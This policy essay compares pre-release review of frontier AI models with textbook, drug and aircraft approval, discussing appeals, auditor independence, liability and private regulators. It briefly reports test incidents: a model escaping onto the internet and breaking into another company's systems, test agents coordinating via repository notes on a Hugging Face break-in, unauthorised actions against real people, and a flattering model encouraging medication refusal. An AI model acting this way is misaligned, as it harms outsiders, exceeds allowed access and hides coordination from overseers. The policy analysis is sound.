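Written reasons let a publisher fix a book without guessing what was wrong. Japan's ministry gives a page, a passage and a line of explanation for each fault. AI reviewers can often be equally specific, but when the American government acted against Anthropic in June 2026, it gave the company 90 minutes to take down two models, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). The two sides disagreed about what had happened, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).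 David Sacks, a former White House adviser, described a serious jailbreak, or way around a model's safeguards, that Anthropic had refused to fix. Anthropic described a narrow one that exposed a handful of minor software flaws, all of which the government already knew about. A written finding might not have ended the dispute, but outsiders could have used it to judge which account was closer to the truth.

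Giving developers a chance to revise would work well for AI because they can fix some flaws quickly. Within one business day, OpenAI fixed the flaw that American testers had found in ChatGPT Agent. However, retraining a model to fix one flaw can change how it behaves elsewhere, whereas correcting one page of a textbook leaves the other pages unchanged. New safeguards can also make a model less useful. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) notes that Claude Fable 5 returned with more limits and switched users to weaker models more often. Reviewers should therefore test a revised model with new questions, including some on subjects the developer was not trying to fix. They should also wait to publish their reasons until the developer has fixed the flaw, because readers could use a clear account of a jailbreak to repeat it.

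Court appeals worked slowly for textbooks. Saburō Ienaga's lawsuits in Japan lasted 32 years. An AI developer can't wait even one year, because its model would be obsolete by the time the developer won. A useful appeal would need a deadline of a few weeks, a judge who can see classified evidence, and a written standard the judge can check the decision against.

Appeals also tend to come from developers, who have the money and the motive to challenge a refusal. The people a bad model might harm usually don't know beforehand that they will be affected, so they can't challenge an approval. If reviewers mostly fear blame for approving something dangerous, as drug regulators do, lawsuits from developers partly offset that fear. But if reviewers already depend on the industry, lawsuits would add to the pressure to approve.

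A review is harder for any one party to control when different people write the standard, examine the product, decide whether to approve it and buy it. Japan divides these jobs among a ministry, its specialists and council, the minister and local boards. Texas's education agency, by contrast, runs the review, sells its own courses and funds the districts that buy them. The American order on AI lets the director of the NSA help set the threshold and decide which models reach it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this arrangement leaves no outside expert in a position to catch mistakes.

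The federation, a policy research group, proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to do the assessments. Federal agencies would still make the decisions. The centres don't depend on developers for money, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. But they do depend on the Defense Department, which buys AI itself. In June 2026, Anthropic was fighting the department in court over a decision to blacklist the company. So the proposal protects better against industry capture than against political capture. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bipartisan House bill, wants a civilian agency in charge instead.

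Approving several products limits the damage from any one mistake and leaves room for disagreement. Lower Saxony had 13 approved books for ninth-grade German, so one reviewer's taste did not determine what every pupil read. People can choose among AI models in the same way, which is a good answer to disputes about a chatbot's tone or politics. But choice does not protect patients from criminals who use AI to attack hospitals, because the criminals can pick a model that helps them, however many safer ones exist.

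Texas recently made vendors financially responsible for errors in future work on the state's own materials, according to The Texas Tribune. This works because a missing page is easy to identify and a printer can price the replacement. A government department could put similar terms in a contract for an AI model, but most of the serious harms people fear from AI would fall on strangers who have no contract with the developer and may be unable to show that its model was involved. The damage could also exceed what the developer can pay.

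Approval can also weaken liability. Londoño asks whether a developer whose false safety claim passed review would still have to pay for the harm. Texas protects teachers who faithfully follow approved lessons from certain kinds of discipline, which is fair because they didn't write the lessons. The same protection for a developer would reward it for getting a faulty product past the examiners. The NTIA, a telecommunications agency in the US Commerce Department, has suggested that independent evaluation of AI may depend on exposure to liability, perhaps including the auditors' own.

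A duty to correct errors after approval depends on people reporting problems and on the producer being able to correct copies already released. A developer can correct a model it runs on its own computers, but not the copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. Nolan reports that the American framework appears to leave out open-weight models, although a mistake made before release is hardest to undo for those models.

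### Features that would fail

Examiners can't read everything a model will write, so they also need to look at how the developer made it. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks companies to let outside evaluators examine their training, safeguards and oversight as well as their models. Japan's textbook council similarly wants publishers to list the people who will edit and proofread a book after approval. These checks are indirect, and a careful company can still produce a dangerous model. But they may reveal problems that sampling the model's output would miss, such as a safety team too small to read its own test results.

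Textbook boards approve a fixed edition, which would not work for AI because developers keep changing their models. Reviewers could instead approve a particular version with particular tools, and review it again when either changes significantly. Japan's textbook council keeps out unpredictable software, but AI reviewers can't do the same because unpredictable software is what they have to review.

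Textbook boards got most of their power from public purchasing. Japan's government pays for every elementary and junior high textbook, and Texas pays districts extra to choose from its list. The American government is an important customer for AI companies, but a model it refuses to buy would still have other buyers. Purchasing rules can still work for the AI that the government itself uses, because a department can ask for any safeguards it likes.

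A government list might influence private buyers anyway. Some makers of open-weight models told Nolan that their exclusion from the American framework could push customers towards "government-approved" closed models. Banks and hospitals may find it easier to defend buying a listed model, much as small Texas districts kept buying listed textbooks after the law stopped requiring them to. Officials would then have considerable power over the market that no law had given them.

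Territorial review suits textbooks because Bavaria's curriculum matters mostly in Bavaria, but AI models and their effects cross borders. American export controls on two Anthropic models locked out cyber defenders in allied countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A model that passes a lenient review in one country can also help criminals attack people in another. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the United States can't stop the spread of frontier AI through export controls, though it can regulate AI at home.

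Governments could accept one another's test results, as Saarland accepted textbook approvals from neighbouring states. That would spare developers repeated reviews, but the first reviewer's mistakes would spread to every country that relied on its results. As a compromise, governments could share the evidence and draw their own conclusions, which would at least give several teams a chance to notice a mistake.

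An unpublished textbook can't hurt pupils, so reviewers lose nothing by waiting until it is ready to print. AI models have already caused trouble before release, sometimes during the safety tests themselves. Nolan reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a hacking test because the company running it had misconfigured the test. The model then broke into another company's systems and made unauthorised changes. At OpenAI, agents testing an unreleased model began leaving one another notes in a software repository in early May 2026. They eventually shared partial attacks and divided up the work, and OpenAI's researchers traced a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face to this collaboration.

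Britain's AISI, a government body, also counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its tests in July, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards.

The American framework reportedly asks companies to submit models that are nearly ready to launch, and to hold them in secure facilities with limited staff access during the review. Reviewing at that stage makes sense for judging the final product, but it misses the months when a company's own staff may already have been using the model. An earlier check, before a powerful model gets access to internal systems or the internet, could focus on whether the developer can contain it. The full review would still follow once the safeguards were finished. Two checks would take more work than one, and some models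 in the first round would never be released to the public.

### Are drugs or aircraft a better model?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed treating AI models more like aircraft. In June 2026 he called for qualified outsiders to test them for four kinds of danger: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw a model that failed, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Others prefer to compare AI with drugs, and officials had spoken of an "FDA for AI" before the June executive order ruled out a licence (Lennett, 2026, in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

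Drug regulators have a big advantage over textbook boards, which rarely ask for evidence of what a product does to people. Regulators require a company to try a new drug on a small group, then on larger ones, and to compare the results with those of people who didn't take it. AI developers could likewise release a model to a few randomly chosen users before everyone else, with reviewers deciding in advance what to measure.

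The FDA also approves a drug for particular uses. This works for AI when the use is narrow, and by May 2024 the agency had approved over 800 medical devices that used AI, according to *Certified Safe*. But a general-purpose model has no set list of uses. The same chatbot helps one person with taxes and another with a marriage, so no obvious trial would show that it is safe.

Aircraft regulators can draw on a century of engineering knowledge about how metal fatigues and how engines fail, and they can order airlines to repair every plane of a type when an accident reveals a fault. AI reviewers have less to work with. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) observes that it is still very hard to build evaluations that measure what their makers intend, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. An AI reviewer could therefore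 copy every step of aircraft certification and still not know what a result meant.

A technical subject does not guarantee independent review either. The American aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes then crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Reviewers of aircraft, textbooks and AI models are all tempted to rely on the producer, because it knows its product better than any official does.

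Comparing AI review to drug or aircraft review makes the most sense if AI review concerns physical harm. Reviewers can judge whether a model can help build a weapon without agreeing on what patriotism means. Most of the serious proposals for blocking releases concern dangers of this kind, so the Texas board's disputes may seem irrelevant.

The case for comparing chatbots to textbooks is that both tell people about religion, history and elections. Drug review can be political, but drugs don't express opinions. Governments already have views on what chatbots should say, as China's tests for "core socialist values" and Trump's order on "woke AI" show. A reviewer who can block a model as a weapons risk could instead threaten its developer over its politics. Londoño thinks the danger of retaliation is especially high for a product that can create expressive content.

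Textbook review and the review of aircraft and drugs are both useful models for AI if reviewers apply them to different questions. A law could limit the power to refuse a model to a short list of physical dangers, for which aircraft and drug review offer better methods. For contested content, the textbook record supports letting several products compete and making developers disclose the instructions they give them. Physical dangers and contested content won't always be easy to separate. OpenAI's flattering model supported people who stopped taking their medication, so its conversational style was also a medical matter. Florida rejected mathematics books over critical race theory, which suggests that reviewers can raise political objections even in technical subjects, so a legal limit on their power would need courts willing to enforce it.

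### Licences, assessors and private regulators

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued that governments needed safety standards, information about what developers were building and a way to enforce the standards, possibly through licences. *Certified Safe* (2024) set out how approval regulation might work and recommended that governments build the necessary expertise and institutions before they began approving or refusing models. South Korea's AI textbooks show the risk of a ministry setting the launch date first.

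Amodei's 2026 proposal also included protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein points out that Anthropic received its export control letter only days later, with neither protection in place. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. A main point of dispute was who would run the tests, according to a Reuters account of the talks relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

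Of all these ideas, the Senate draft is the closest to Japanese textbook authorization, and it includes an appeal, the most important thing missing from the June order. Negotiators hadn't published a text, so it is unclear whether developers would get written reasons or time to revise. The draft would also override state AI laws. Companies would then avoid dealing with dozens of reviewers (German publishers face several), but states couldn't use their own AI laws to catch a danger the federal government missed. The talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). At about the same time, a Republican objection blocked a separate AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

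Other proposals would leave testing to private firms and regulate those firms. Interest in them has grown since the companies in Trump's September pact agreed to hire outside auditors. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, complains that the pact doesn't define who is qualified to audit or what counts as independent. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then judges whether they work. The gap she describes is real, though her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules.

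The AI Evaluator Forum's letter, signed by more than 100 people, says that evaluators working inside AI companies should not be owned or governed by any AI company, should have no other significant business with the company they evaluate, and should not have their pay depend on what they find. These conditions could be awkward to apply. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and that Anthropic conceded in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is a consulting firm that also helps businesses adopt AI, so somebody would have to decide how much of that work counts as significant business with Anthropic.

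The forum also has a more detailed standard for evaluators, but *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds large gaps in it. The standard's check on evaluators' employment misses recent jobs at an AI company, past consulting work and pending job offers. The standard also can't stop evaluators from worrying that they will lose access to the next model if they write a harsh report. Japan's education ministry dealt with part of this problem by telling boards not to appoint reviewers who had worked with a publisher. Such a rule would be harder to apply to AI, because Japan has many teachers to choose from but few people know how to test a frontier model.

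The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) addresses the payment problem by proposing a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in and assign an auditor to each job. Developers would then pay for audits without choosing their auditors.

Bavaria has used much the same arrangement for textbooks, but its verdicts were fairly random because most reviewers judged only a book or two. A clearinghouse should therefore spread the work among a few experienced firms that each see many models, and rotate which firm audits which developer. Its bigger weakness is that developers with something to hide could stay out unless customers or insurers insisted on an audit.

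The federation prefers supervised private auditors partly because it thinks recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. But a federal clearinghouse would face the same political pressure when deciding which auditors to accredit.

Singer and colleagues, in the Carnegie Endowment's study of California's law, start from what they call an evidence dilemma. If lawmakers act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait, people may suffer preventable harm. They see California's mix of disclosure and public checks as a way to gather evidence for better rules later. This is a sensible response to uncertainty, provided somebody does the checking.

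A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a developer can save $20 million by skipping tests it claims to have run, and that the state checks one claim in 12, the rate at which Baden-Württemberg checks most textbooks. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so for a single violation the expected cost of lying is about $83,000. To remove the temptation, the penalty would have to exceed $240 million:

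20 million × 12 = 240 million

Damage to the company's reputation would add to the penalty, and most developers have other reasons to test. But small fines and rare checks would do little to stop a developer without those reasons from skipping the tests.

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed competing private regulators in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set targets, such as a maximum rate of some harm, and license private firms to meet them. Every AI developer would have to buy regulation from one of them, and the government would withdraw the licence of any firm that fell short. The firms would compete to find cheaper and better ways of keeping AI safe, which might help regulation keep up with the technology. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies that would be buying the service. Fathom, a group that promotes a related idea, calls in its *Congressional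 Briefing* for a marketplace that rewards assurance firms for rigour.

Regulators might compete for developers' business by being lenient. Suppose a developer expects to earn $5 million a day from a new model, and one regulator takes 10 days to approve it while a more careful one takes 40. The careful regulator would have to charge $150 million less to compete, and its whole fee is probably smaller than that. Only the threat of losing its licence would stop the faster regulator from cutting corners.

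That threat is credible only if the government can measure results, and the textbook record is discouraging. After years of reviews, there is little evidence that EdReports' ratings identify the books that teach best, even though researchers can compare test scores from thousands of schools. A government would find it much harder to tell whether a private regulator had prevented a disaster or had been lucky. Private regulators therefore look better suited to frequent, countable harms, such as dangerous medical advice, than to rare catastrophes.

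### The case against any gate

Some critics would reject all of these designs because they object to prior approval itself. They argue, among other things, that delay does harm. Pupils can manage with an old textbook for another year, but a hospital waiting for a better model to find flaws in its software may be open to attack in the meantime. The White House seems to have taken this concern seriously. Lennett reports that an earlier draft of its order allowed for a 90-day review, and that the version Trump signed in June 2026 allows for 30 days.

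Whether a delay is worth it depends on numbers nobody has. Suppose a 30-day wait costs users $100 million in lost benefits, a bad model would do $30 billion of damage, and a review would catch half of the bad models. The wait is worthwhile if more than about one model in 150 is bad:

100 million / (0.5 × 30 billion) = 1 / 150

Critics of a gate tend to think the true share is much lower, while supporters think it is higher or that the damage could be far greater. Giving defenders early access reduces the harm from waiting, whichever side is right. The June order already provides for early access, but the government has not published criteria for choosing which defenders get it.

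Critics also argue that review protects established companies. A $5 million review would add 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion model but 50% to the cost of a $10 million one. OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed federal rules in June 2026, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The suspicion is reasonable because even a sincere proposal can serve the company's interests. Smaller labs also complain that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the American framework.

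Lawmakers can reduce this advantage by charging fees in proportion to revenue or by exempting small developers, as California does from most of its requirements. But an exempt company may still produce a dangerous model. A public test that developers can run before applying would also help small companies avoid paying for a review they were bound to fail.

A third objection is that approval may give people false confidence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. Texas, for example, approved Bluebonnet lessons that later needed thousands of corrections. Districts might have examined the lessons more closely without the state's approval.

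Reviewers can best guard against false confidence by claiming less. A reviewer could report that a model failed to complete a particular set of attacks under stated conditions, and list the dangers nobody tested. Desai recommends that audit reports make their scope and limits clear in this way, and Britain's AISI has always refused to certify a model as safe. Users may still read "tested by the government" as "safe". But developers can advertise their own tests even if the government runs none, so going without official review doesn't prevent false confidence either.

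The political objection, that officials who can refuse a product will sometimes do so for bad reasons, is harder to answer because textbook boards provide so much evidence for it. Yet Londoño, who opposes prior approval, thinks the informal American system may be worse than a formal one. A regulator working under a law passed by Congress would at least have to publish its reasoning and allow an appeal. In 2026 the White House used export controls to shut off Anthropic's models and reportedly got OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 by asking. Rejecting a licensing law would leave these powers in place, so American opponents of licensing need to explain how they would restrain them.
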